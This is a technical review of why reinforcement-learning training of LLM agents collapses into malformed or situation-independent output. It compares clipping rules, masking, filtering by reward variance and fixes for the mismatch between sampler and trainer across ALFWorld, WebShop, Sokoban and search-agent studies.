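Timid behaviour, such as typing "inventory" repeatedly, is unlikely to help an agent in ALFWorld. It returns the same text and reduces the reward, whereas a penalty for invalid actions alone would not discourage it. In the PPO comparison, the penalised agent visited more locations and found the target more often than the ordinary agent. When it failed in familiar rooms, 56% of its turns produced repeated observations, compared with 72% for the ordinary agent.

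In WebShop, the penalty, like a per-turn penalty, can make it better for the agent to buy the wrong item and stop than to keep searching. If the agent has a 10% chance of finding the right item and would repeat six pages along the way, the expected value of continuing is 0.10 − 6/40 = −0.05 of a success, which is lower than the 0 it gets for giving up at once.

Dupty and colleagues' results show no sign that this penalty makes agents buy too early. Their WebShop episodes averaged only about a third of a turn shorter than GiGPO's, and their success rate was higher than the published GiGPO result. But shopping agents can buy too early even without the penalty, as Wang and colleagues saw in the remaining failures of an agent trained with reinforcement learning. An average over all episodes could also hide a few hard tasks on which the agent gives up, so a better test would compare purchases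 on tasks that require many returns to the same page.

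## Why do training runs collapse into malformed output?

In a *training collapse*, success falls and does not recover, usually while the gradients become very large and the agent's output becomes malformed. In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues recorded such collapses on ALFWorld with two methods, CISPO and SAPO, which at first learned faster than GRPO. Around step 130, the gradients grew very large, and the model quickly diverged from both its reference model and the policy that had collected its data. The share of well-formed actions dropped sharply, and success fell with it.

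CISPO and SAPO differ from GRPO mainly in how they clip the importance ratio, which suggests that clipping affects stability. Runs with standard clipping can also collapse, and researchers have proposed several other causes.

### Comparing clipping rules

Wang and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time: how it averages the loss, clips the ratio, computes the advantage or selects groups. All runs on ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban began from warm-started 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They ran each method first with its default settings and then with tuned ones, so poorly chosen settings probably didn't cause the collapses.

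The study compared four clipping rules:

- GRPO uses standard clipping, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on each token's ratio.
- CISPO keeps every token in the update and limits only how much weight the token gets. With the study's settings, there is an upper limit but no lower one.
- SAPO replaces the cut-off with a smooth curve that gradually reduces the weight.
- GSPO averages the ratio over a whole response and clips all of its tokens together.

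| Success | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | AIME mathematics, solved in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.36% | 57.71% | 83.90% | 49.96% |
| CISPO | 54.42% | 54.71% | 26.02% | 36.53% |
| SAPO | 25.16% | 52.10% | 30.25% | 45.00% |
| GSPO | 78.61% | 72.48% | 82.22% | 51.29% |

The two looser rules did worse than GRPO on every task, by only 3 to 6 points on WebShop but by more than 50 on Sokoban.

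### How loose clipping keeps pushing on failures

The clipping rule sets how strongly the update pushes on each token. For a token in a failed response, whose probability training pushes down, the study's ALFWorld settings give these weights:

| Token's importance ratio | Standard clipping | CISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
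| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Standard clipping stops pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen by a fifth. CISPO and SAPO still push it down at about half strength when it has fallen by half. In this study, one round of data can supply up to 25 updates, so they can keep pushing it down for a long time.

#### Where the lost probability goes

A language model scores every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so any probability one token loses goes to the others. This is often harmless. If an agent looked in the wrong cabinet, for example, most of the lost probability may go to other cabinets. But where a response has to open its action tag, only one continuation is correct, and any probability it loses goes to malformed text.

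Suppose the correct tag starts with a probability of 0.90, some stray text has 0.07 and a broken tag has 0.03. If small updates act directly on the scores and keep pushing the correct tag down, the probabilities change like this:

| | Start | Standard clipping stops | Correct tag has lost half its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Stray text | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
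| Broken tag | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The stray text gains the most because the gradient raises each alternative's score in proportion to its current probability. By the last column, the agent is more likely to write malformed output than to open the tag correctly.

Standard clipping slows this process but can't prevent it. The probability ratios for the next round of data are relative to the updated policy, so the tag can lose another fifth of its probability.

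#### Why would training push down a correct tag?

Failed responses usually contain correct tags too, and their negative advantage applies to every token, including those tags. Successful responses push the same tags up, but may not offset the failures. For example, suppose two attempts in a group succeed after 10 turns each and six fail after 50 each. If every turn gets its trajectory's advantage, the 20 successful turns contribute 20 × 1.73 = 35 to the push on the opening tag, while the 300 failed turns contribute 300 × −0.58 = −173. The net effect is a strong push against the opening tag, even though it didn't cause the failures.

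A format penalty should counteract this, but it has almost no effect in groups where some attempts succeed. Such groups become more common as the agent improves, which could help explain why the agent can later lose a format it learned early.

### Do failed, low-ratio responses cause the collapse?

Wang and colleagues first looked for the source of the collapse by counting tokens whose ratios fell outside the standard limits. As SAPO collapsed, the number of these tokens grew rapidly, and most came from failed responses and had ratios below the lower limit. Stable runs had few such tokens, and they were more evenly split between those below the lower limit and those above the upper one.

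Next, they sorted responses into eight classes, by whether the advantage was positive or negative, whether the ratio was above or below 1, and whether entropy was high or low. They measured how much each class contributed to the model's distance from its reference model. During the collapse, the contribution of failed responses with ratios below 1 rose abruptly, while entropy made less difference.

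This evidence is only correlational, and part of the pattern would appear whatever caused the collapse. An agent that has stopped writing readable commands produces more failed responses. A low ratio also means the policy has moved away from a response, so low-ratio responses will be common whenever the policy changes quickly.

The masking experiment is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues left a response out of the loss if its advantage was negative and its tokens had, on average, become less probable by more than a set amount. They compared this with a KL penalty five times as large and with larger update batches, which reduce the number of updates made on old data.

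| Success on ALFWorld | CISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.42% | 25.16% |
| Larger KL penalty | 38.46% | 48.05% |
| Larger update batch | 21.59% | 64.30% |
| Failed, low-ratio responses masked | 78.88% | 76.92% |

Masking prevented the collapse in both methods and brought them level with GSPO. A larger batch degraded CISPO's performance but improved SAPO's by 39 points, contrary to the paper's claim that a larger batch degrades performance.

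The experiment supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that the low ratio made these responses harmful, because masking any large set of failures would also weaken the downward push. Masking an equal number of failed responses at random would show whether the choice of responses matters.

### Clipping whole responses and limiting stale data

GSPO removes low-ratio failures without a separate mask. It takes the geometric mean of the token ratios,

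$$s=\left(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T\right)^{1/T}$$

and clips every token in the response if $s$ leaves a narrow range. Suppose one token in a failed response of 100 tokens has lost half its probability and the other 99 haven't changed. Then $s=0.5^{1/100}=0.993$, which is below the study's lower limit of 0.997 on ALFWorld, so the whole response drops out of the update. Standard clipping would remove one token and keep pushing down the other 99, including any correct tags.

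In the study's preliminary tuning, making that range about ten times narrower than the best setting lowered success by almost 10 points.

Ratios also drift further from 1 when the program makes more updates on each round of data. In the staleness experiment, Wang and colleagues collected 8, 16 or 32 groups per round, which would allow about 12, 25 or 50 updates if every episode reached the turn limit. ALFWorld success fell from 60.80% with 8 groups to 58.38% with 16 and 52.71% with 32. In mathematics, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 26.95% to 19.53% as the data became staler.

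These results show that stale data can lower performance, but not that it caused a collapse. The ALFWorld results for 8 and 16 groups are also too close to tell apart. The main GRPO run also collected 16 groups per round and reached 62.36%, so a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

### Combining the stable parts in SAMPO

Wang and colleagues combined GSPO's clipping, GiGPO's step advantages and dynamic filtering into a method called SAMPO. It reached success rates of 92.72% on ALFWorld, 77.73% on WebShop and 88.86% on Sokoban, for an average of 86.4%, compared with 68.0% for GRPO. The caption of the results table gives 74.08% for WebShop, but the 77.73% in the rows is probably the intended figure because it is consistent with the table's overall average.

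Filtering is the doubtful part of this combination. On ALFWorld, it lowered GRPO's score by about 13 points and GiGPO's by more than 20, although the paper finds that filtering generally helps GiGPO. The study includes no version of SAMPO without the filter, so it can't rule out that filtering also lowers SAMPO's score on ALFWorld.

Masking discards failed responses that the policy has already moved away from, while filtering discards groups of failures whether or not the policy has moved away from them. Filtering therefore also removes failures that would teach the agent to avoid malformed output.

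### Turns that neither act nor answer

Standard clipping also allows large updates when a token in a failed response has become more probable since it was sampled, because clipping doesn't limit the update in that case. Suppose the model sampled a token with probability 0.0001 and updates on other text raised this to 0.01. The ratio of new to old probability is then 100, so the token has 100 times its original weight.

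Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *SimpleTIR* that multi-turn training often collapses into malformed output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. Program output can look unlike the text the model learned from, which makes the model less certain about what to write next. It then samples improbable tokens more often, and these go into the next prompt and make the following turn more erratic.

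Improbable tokens also produce large gradients when the ratio is 1. For a sampled token $c$, the size of the gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $j$. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and samples it, this is about 0.014. If it samples a different token with a probability of 0.001, the value is about 1.41, or 100 times as large.

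Xue and colleagues noticed that broken trajectories often contain a *void turn*, which has neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. It may stop halfway through the code or repeat the same text. Their remedy is to leave the whole trajectory out of the loss if it contains even one void turn. These are the best scores each version reached within 1,000 updates:

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
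|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Leave out the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Leave out the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| End the attempt at a void turn but still train on it | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Leave out trajectories with void turns | 50.5% | 88.4% |

The filter clearly helped, but the table doesn't support every part of the explanation. If improbable or high-ratio tokens were the whole problem, removing them should have helped much more. Xue and colleagues reply that the thresholds are hard to set and that removing single tokens still leaves the good early turns of a failed attempt penalized. The experiment shows that training on these trajectories did harm, but not that unfamiliar tool output produced them.

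Filtering out void turns was much less effective for search agents. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran several training methods on questions that require multiple searches. With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205, and the filter delayed the collapse only to step 65. With Llama-3.2-3B, the filter delayed it from step 40 to step 54.

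### When failures pull down correct responses

A search agent can collapse even when its queries are well-formed, because failed and successful attempts often begin the same way. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and one success and five failures begin with the same useful query. The query receives +1.73 once and −0.58 five times, for a total of about −1.15, so training makes it less likely.

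Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, tracked the probability of correct responses during GRPO training. The probability hardly changed at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose throughout. After step 120 the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

They also took the model from different points in training, applied a single GRPO update on one question at a time, and measured how the probability of its correct responses changed. Between steps 120 and 140, the update lowered this probability for more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect attempts. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a successful one. This similarity had grown over the same period that the updates became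 more harmful to correct responses.

An extra penalty prevented the collapse. It applies only when a response's total probability falls, and only to the tokens responsible for the fall. Compared with ordinary GRPO, average results on seven question-answering benchmarks improved by 45.2% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model. These are relative gains over a baseline that had collapsed, so they mainly measure the value of keeping training stable.

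#### Balancing rewards and penalties

Wu and colleagues saw similar runs degrade into mixtures of letters and symbols, then into endless repetition of a single word or character. Failures had outweighed successes through almost all of training. They also estimated how many search steps in failed attempts were good, counting a step as good if successful attempts had found all the documents it retrieved. By this measure, 43.97% of the penalised steps with Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct.

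Their method, CalibAdv, makes three changes:

1. It reduces the penalty on a search step according to the share of its documents that successful attempts also found.
2. On final answers, it scales up the positive advantages until their total equals that of the negative ones.
3. It puts the tag that opens the reasoning into the prompt, so training no longer changes the tag's probability.

The third change directly addresses the problem in the softmax example. The opening tag appears in both good and bad attempts, and Wu and colleagues found that it was among the tokens that clipping affected most.

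| Method with Qwen2.5-7B | Collapse | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | step 58 of 205 | 49.15 |
| Void-turn filter | step 65 of 205 | 49.55 |
| Penalty on falling probability | none | 54.70 |
| CalibAdv | none | 56.70 |

The F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Two quite different remedies prevented the collapse, and both limit the damage that failures do to text the agent should keep. This supports the general explanation but doesn't establish which of CalibAdv's changes mattered most.

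### Token ratios and turn ratios

An agent acts once per turn, but standard clipping applies to single tokens. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, argue that this mismatch contributes to collapse. They examined a failed PPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B to search for answers. Between steps 250 and 300, the critic's advantages became highly variable and the share of valid actions dropped. The gradients then exploded, and success collapsed.

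In responses from just before the collapse, most of the clipped tokens were angle brackets and other formatting symbols, which occur in every turn but carry no information about the answer. The agent then broke the required format more and more often, so its searches stopped working.

Li and colleagues gave all tokens in a turn the same ratio, the geometric mean of their individual ratios. In one comparison, this greatly reduced the gradients. Success still dropped sharply at times, when the gradient norm spiked to between 1,000 and 2,000.

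A second measure therefore estimates how much of the update comes from clipped tokens and shrinks the whole update when that contribution is large. In results averaged over three runs, PPO with both measures improved on two question-answering datasets without collapsing.

The GRPO version used only the second measure and also remained stable. This weakens the case that the mismatch between tokens and turns is the main cause of collapse. Taking smaller steps when much of the batch is unreliable may matter more than using one ratio per turn.

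#### Why did GSPO collapse here?

GSPO collapsed on a search task in Li and colleagues' experiments but was stable in *ARLArena*. The two studies probably apply it to different amounts of text. *ARLArena* splits every trajectory into single turns, so a "whole response" is one turn and GSPO already uses a turn-level ratio. If a search trajectory is kept as one sample, GSPO averages over several turns, which can hide a large change in one of them.

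For example, suppose that every token in one of five equally long turns has lost 10% of its probability and the others haven't changed. The ratio for that turn is 0.90, but for the whole trajectory it is $0.9^{1/5}=0.98$. The effect of clipping whole sequences therefore depends on whether a sequence is a turn or a trajectory, so papers need to state which they use. The tasks and clipping limits also differ, so this may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

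### When the sampler and trainer disagree

Training usually runs the same model in two programs, one built to generate text quickly and the other to compute gradients. The programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this error from ordinary changes in the policy. Let $q$ be the probability in the sampling program, $p$ the probability in the training program before any update, and $\pi_\theta$ the current probability in the training program. Then

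$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{p}\times\frac{p}{q}$$

The first factor on the right is the ratio that PPO normally clips, and the second is the disagreement between the programs. If $q=0.10$ and $p=0.15$, the first factor is 1 before the first update, so clipping has no effect even though the true ratio is already 1.5.

#### Removing the disagreement

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports the cleanest test of any proposed cause of collapse. It introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match those of the training program, and compares it with vLLM, a widely used sampling program, while keeping the rest of the training the same.

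One comparison trained a mathematics model with 30 billion parameters using vLLM and VeXact. The training reward reached 0.574 with vLLM, then fell to 0.255 after step 280, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753. Training made only one update per batch, so stale data could not explain the difference. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. This design is especially vulnerable to tiny numerical differences because they can change which subnetworks the model uses.

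GRPO also failed with vLLM on a smaller model that has no such subnetworks. The reward dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and eventually fell almost to zero. With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93. Using the sampler's probabilities in the denominator of the ratio avoided the final drop with vLLM, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. Runs with two other random seeds supported the same conclusion.

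The average disagreement was small, but some tokens' log-probabilities differed by almost 1, which means their probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. Another test checked whether each update moved token probabilities in the direction of their advantages. With vLLM, 17.3% moved the wrong way, while with VeXact none did.

#### Correcting what remains

Exact agreement can make sampling slower, so many systems correct the mismatch instead. They multiply each token's loss by $p/q$, capped at an upper limit, and reject responses whose total disagreement is too large. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, combining the two corrections brought vLLM close to the VeXact result. Two other remedies, described in *FP8-RL* (2026), are to replay the sampler's choice of subnetworks during training and to use a number format with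 smaller rounding errors.

Agents add further reasons for the probabilities computed during acting and training to differ. *RTPO* (2026) points out that a program may shorten the history while the agent acts but compute the training probabilities from the full history. The two probabilities are then based on different text, so they would differ even with exact arithmetic. The program may also save a response as text and later split it into different tokens from those the model generated. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends passing the original token IDs to the trainer, which avoids this error.

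### Which causes have experiments confirmed?

An intervention changes the suspected cause and checks whether the collapse still happens. The proposed causes differ in how directly researchers have done this.

| Proposed cause | Intervention | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Different probabilities in the sampler and trainer | Making them equal kept training stable | The tests used mathematics, not multi-turn agents |
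| Failed responses with low ratios | Masking them rescued CISPO and SAPO on ALFWorld | Masking other failures might also have worked |
| Falling probability of correct responses | Penalising the fall prevented collapse in search agents | The penalty also keeps the policy closer to its earlier behaviour |
| Trajectories with void turns | Removing them more than doubled the AIME score | In search, the filter only delayed the collapse |
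| Token ratios that ignore turns | Turn ratios reduced the gradients | Sharp drops remained, and a method without turn ratios was also stable |

The evidence for other explanations is mainly correlational. *T²PO* (Wang et al.) attributes collapse to "hesitation", meaning long reasoning and repeated turns that add little information. Under several random seeds, success fell as gradients and KL divergence exploded. The paper's method raised success, but it cuts reasoning short and resamples turns, so the improvement doesn't show that hesitation caused the original collapses.

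Exploding gradients are probably not the first cause either. In Li and colleagues' failed run, valid actions became rare before the gradients exploded. Deng and colleagues found that the reward began to decline before the explosion. In the GRPO runs with vLLM, the reward fell long before the gradients spiked, and one common measure of KL divergence stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps. Very large gradients can end a run that is already failing, but monitoring only gradients may reveal the problem too late to save the run. The share of valid actions and the probability of correct responses are better early warnings.

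## Why does an agent's reasoning become repetitive or stop depending on the situation?

An agent's reasoning can deteriorate while its responses stay well formed and its reward stays high. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues compared what a bandit agent wrote at the start of training and at step 150 when choosing between two options called Dragon and Phoenix. At first its reasoning varied. In one response it associated Dragon with strength and reliability and Phoenix with speed, while in another it argued that Phoenix would probably give a higher average reward. By step 150, the agent said it would pick Dragon in all the printed responses, in nearly identical words and without giving a reason.

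Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. The agent learns from text it wrote itself, so wording that happens to precede a rewarded action becomes more probable, appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced again. Other lines of reasoning eventually become too rare for training to compare them with the dominant one.

The fixed phrase leads to the right choice, since Dragon's reward averages 0.25 and Phoenix's is always 0.15. An agent that sees the same two names every time also has no changing situation to reason about. Repeating the phrase would hurt the agent's performance only when it has to work out something new.

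### How early do the warning signs appear?

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues looked for warnings in the reward spread, the standard deviation of the rewards among attempts at the same task. They report these times for their PPO runs:

| | Reward spread | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | drops sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around step 70 | peaks at step 120 |
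| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 |

The warning came 50 steps ahead in the FrozenLake run, but there was none in the Sokoban run. The bandit run is harder to interpret. An agent that always takes the safe option gets a reward of 0.15 every time, so its rewards have a spread of 0, while always taking the risky option gives a spread of 0.43. The spread may have reached its low point at step 70 because the agent preferred the safe option then and had not yet learned that the risky one gives more reward on average. That would explain why its reward kept rising for another 50 steps.

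A falling spread is ambiguous for ordinary tasks too. If success is worth 1 and has probability $p$, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.3 at a success rate of either 10% or 90%. In the FrozenLake run, the spread dropped while performance was near its best, so at step 40 the drop would have looked like a sign of improvement.

Entropy gave a less precise signal. It declined steadily in a healthy FrozenLake run with GRPO, but rose suddenly or swung erratically when runs on the bandit and Sokoban collapsed. Runs were unlikely to recover after a gradient spike, which occurred at step 90 in FrozenLake, 110 in Sokoban and 170 on the bandit.

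### Training only on tasks with varied outcomes

If collapse follows a loss of variety in rewards, one remedy is to train on tasks whose rewards still vary. Wang and colleagues rank the tasks in each batch by reward spread and discard the lowest-ranked, leaving tasks the agent solves only some of the time.

On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks extended the stable period from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO runs benefited less. Wang and colleagues settled on keeping 25%, which is severe because their batches contain eight tasks with 16 attempts each, leaving only two tasks for each update.

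The full method, StarPO-S, combines this filter with a critic and, following DAPO, drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 while leaving the lower limit at 0.8. A token sampled at a probability of 0.10 can then rise to 0.128, instead of 0.12, before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, so training can reinforce uncommon but successful wording slightly more. In a separate test with PPO, raising the limit increased peak success and delayed collapse, and so did dropping the penalty.

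StarPO-S made little difference on WebShop, where rewards already varied a lot. It kept training from collapsing, but stable training did not guarantee good performance. StarPO-S solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles and 21.8% of FrozenLake games, while a model trained only to imitate 1,000 solutions found by exhaustive search solved 74.6% and 23%.

### Varied text that ignores the situation

Repetitive reasoning within one situation is easy to detect because the entropy of the reasoning falls. An agent can also write varied reasoning that would fit any situation. *RAGEN-2* (Wang et al.) calls this *template collapse*.

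*RAGEN* gives an example of such reasoning from a WebShop episode in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model had to buy a beige pillow. The model wrote the same sentence about searching for beige pillows of the right size and price on turns 2, 3 and 9, although it was choosing a product on turn 2 and a colour on turn 3. On turn 9, it clicked on black directly after writing that sentence.

*GTR* (2025) describes a similar failure, called thought collapse, in agents that read images. In Points24, a game where the player combines four cards into a formula equal to 24, one agent named different cards at different steps of the same unfinished formula and made invalid moves. In ALFWorld, an agent whose task was to put a keychain in a safe kept writing that the image contained nothing useful.

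#### Splitting variety into two parts

Let $X$ be the situation, meaning everything in the prompt, and let $Z$ be the reasoning that follows. The total variety of the reasoning then splits into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The first part, $I(X;Z)$, is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the situation that produced it. The second part, $H(Z\mid X)$, is the entropy that remains when the situation is fixed, which measures how much the reasoning varies from one attempt to the next.

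Suppose an agent faces two situations equally often, a closed fridge and a microwave with an egg in hand. It might reason in any of these ways:

| Reasoning | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z\mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely texts about the fridge, two others about the microwave | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One text about the fridge, another about the microwave | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The same two texts in both situations, equally likely | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
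| One text in both situations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows template collapse, because a reader could not tell from either text whether the agent was at the fridge or the microwave. The usual entropy measure, $H(Z\mid X)$, misses this. It is 0.69 there, the same as in the first row, where all the reasoning fits the situation. The second row shows the opposite error, since zero entropy suggests a problem even though the agent always writes something appropriate.

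#### Matching each text to its prompt

Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly, because the number of possible texts is too large. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues estimate it from the current batch:

1. Take the $P$ prompts in the batch and the reasoning texts the agent wrote for each.
2. For every text, compute its log-probability under its own prompt and under each of the other prompts.
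3. Count how often the text's own prompt gives it the highest probability. This share is the retrieval accuracy.

Random guessing among eight prompts would be right 12.5% of the time, so an accuracy near that level means the reasoning contains almost no information about the situation.

A second version takes the text's log-probability under its own prompt, subtracts the log of its average probability across all prompts, and divides the difference by the text's length. In the table's third row, the text has probability 0.5 under both prompts, so the difference is $\log 0.5-\log 0.5=0$. In the second row, it has probability 1 under its own prompt and 0 under the other, so the difference before division is $\log 1-\log 0.5=0.69$. Wang and colleagues also rescale the result and smooth it over time.

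The estimate needs no second model, but matching each of 128 texts to each of eight prompts takes 1,024 probability calculations, of which training would otherwise need only 128.

In the Sokoban runs without a filter, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Nearly all responses could be correctly formatted even in runs whose reasoning hardly depended on the prompt, so the share of correctly formatted responses did not reveal the problem.

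### Why would training erase the link?

The explanation in *RAGEN-2* starts from the part of the update that comes from reward. For a prompt $x$, let $R$ be the reward, $b$ the mean reward on that prompt, and $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ the direction that makes the sampled text more probable. The task gradient is

$$g_{\text{task}}(x)=\mathbb E\big[(R-b)\,s\big]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors, which gives

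$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E[(R-b)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\|s\|^2}=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\|s\|^2}$$

So if attempts at a task earn nearly the same reward, the task gradient must be small. In the earlier examples, the reward's standard deviation was 0.43 for two successes in eight attempts and 0.05 for eight failures with four penalties, so the upper bound on the gradient is almost nine times lower for the failures.

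The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the reward, so they stay at full strength even when rewards barely vary. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six bins by reward variance and found that the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in every bin. When few prompts have varied rewards, these two terms can determine the direction of the update.

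#### Which term does the damage?

The entropy bonus is a plausible cause. The agent in the second row of the table has one suitable text for each situation. A bonus for entropy within each situation rewards it for sometimes using another text, and it already uses the microwave text elsewhere. If it ends up using both texts equally often in both situations, $H(Z\mid X)$ rises from 0 to 0.69, $H(Z)$ stays at 0.69, and the mutual information drops to 0, as in the third row.

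The case against the KL penalty is weaker. The penalty pulls the agent towards the reference model's behaviour on the same prompt, and the reference model's reasoning depends on the prompt. *RAGEN-2* includes a proof that a policy close enough to its reference model must have nearly the same mutual information. In one set of runs, adding either KL or entropy regularisation kept the mutual-information estimate stable throughout training, as filtering did, while the estimate fell sharply in the run with no filter. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that these terms cause the collapse. The strength of each term probably matters, and a small entropy bonus may do no harm.

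#### The argument changes under GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor that made the task gradient small. This is why a penalty of 0.1 could dominate groups of failures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the cancellation in an appendix, and they show that the noise in such an update has a lower limit that grows as the variance shrinks. GRPO therefore magnifies chance differences in low-variance groups, which causes trouble even if the KL or entropy term doesn't dominate the update.

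PPO is also affected by noise, because the derivation assumes that the baseline equals the true mean reward. If the critic predicts 0.3 for a task on which all eight attempts fail, every attempt gets an advantage of −0.3. The resulting gradient contributions would cancel if averaged over infinitely many samples, but they don't in a batch of eight. This may be why Wang and colleagues still measured sizeable task gradients on prompts with almost no reward variance.

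### What does filtering by reward variance keep?

The filter in *RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, normally 90%. If the eight prompts in a batch have variances of 12, 8, 5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first three account for 25 of the total 25.4, so the filter drops the other five. On Sokoban, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight.

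This rule can keep a group in which every attempt fails. Each Sokoban action lowers the reward by 0.1 and a malformed response lowers it by another 0.1, so failed attempts can earn different rewards. If every attempt in a batch of eight groups fails and the groups' reward variances are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and four zeros, the filter keeps the first four groups. The agent can still learn from them to use the tags correctly and waste fewer moves. The success-based filter in *ARLArena* would discard all eight groups, so the agent could not learn about format from them.

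The difference matters mainly early in training. Once some groups contain successes, their reward variance is much larger than that of the all-failure groups, so the variance filter drops the all-failure groups too. If the only rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the two filters treat all-failure groups the same way from the start.

#### Training on one quarter of the prompts

To test whether reward variance matters, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban four times. They ranked the prompts in every batch by reward variance and used only one quarter of them in each run.

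| Prompts used | Reported variance | Success | Estimated dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

Success is level across the last two rows, although the paper describes a steady decline from top to bottom. The main difference is between the upper half and the lower half. Success is worth more than 10 points in Sokoban, so a group that mixes successes and failures would have a variance far above 0.2. The lower two runs therefore trained only on groups where every attempt had the same outcome, mostly failure, which explains the difference. The experiment is convincing evidence that an agent learns more from groups containing both outcomes. It provides less evidence about whether variance matters beyond that, or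 whether the KL and entropy terms caused the weaker link between prompt and reasoning.

#### How much filtering helps

These are the highest success rates, in percent, that models reached without the filter and then with it:

| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 3B | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| GRPO, 3B | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
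| DAPO, 3B | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| PPO, 7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics questions, and in Countdown the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Filtering raised the average in every row, but most of the large gains were on Sokoban, and GRPO lost 3 points on FrozenLake. The 16-point gain for PPO on Sokoban is uncertain, because other comparisons in the same paper, apparently with the same model and batch size, show gains of 8, 11 and 20 points.

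Using more prompts per batch, with fewer attempts at each, helped PPO about as much as filtering. Without a filter, PPO solved 15.6% of Sokoban puzzles when each batch had eight prompts with 16 attempts each, and 23.6% when it had 128 prompts with one attempt each. Filtering the eight-prompt batches also gave 23.6%. PPO has a critic and doesn't need several attempts at the same task, so more varied tasks may be the easier remedy. The two methods can also be combined. With 32 prompts and four attempts each, filtering raised success from 24.2% to 27.4%. Filtering also cut the time per training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer groups went into the update.

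#### When the variance is only luck

Reward variance is useful when it comes from differences in what the agent did, but in a random environment it can also come from chance. Suppose an agent follows the same plan 16 times on a slippery lake and reaches the goal eight times. The reward variance is then as large as possible, so the filter ranks this task at the top, even though there are no different plans to compare.

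Wang and colleagues tested this by making FrozenLake more random. Filtering had a clear advantage when up to 50% of moves were random, but lost it at 80% to 100%. In their main experiments, only 2% of moves were random. In the first *RAGEN* study, the player moved as intended only a third of the time, so the two papers' FrozenLake results come from quite different games.

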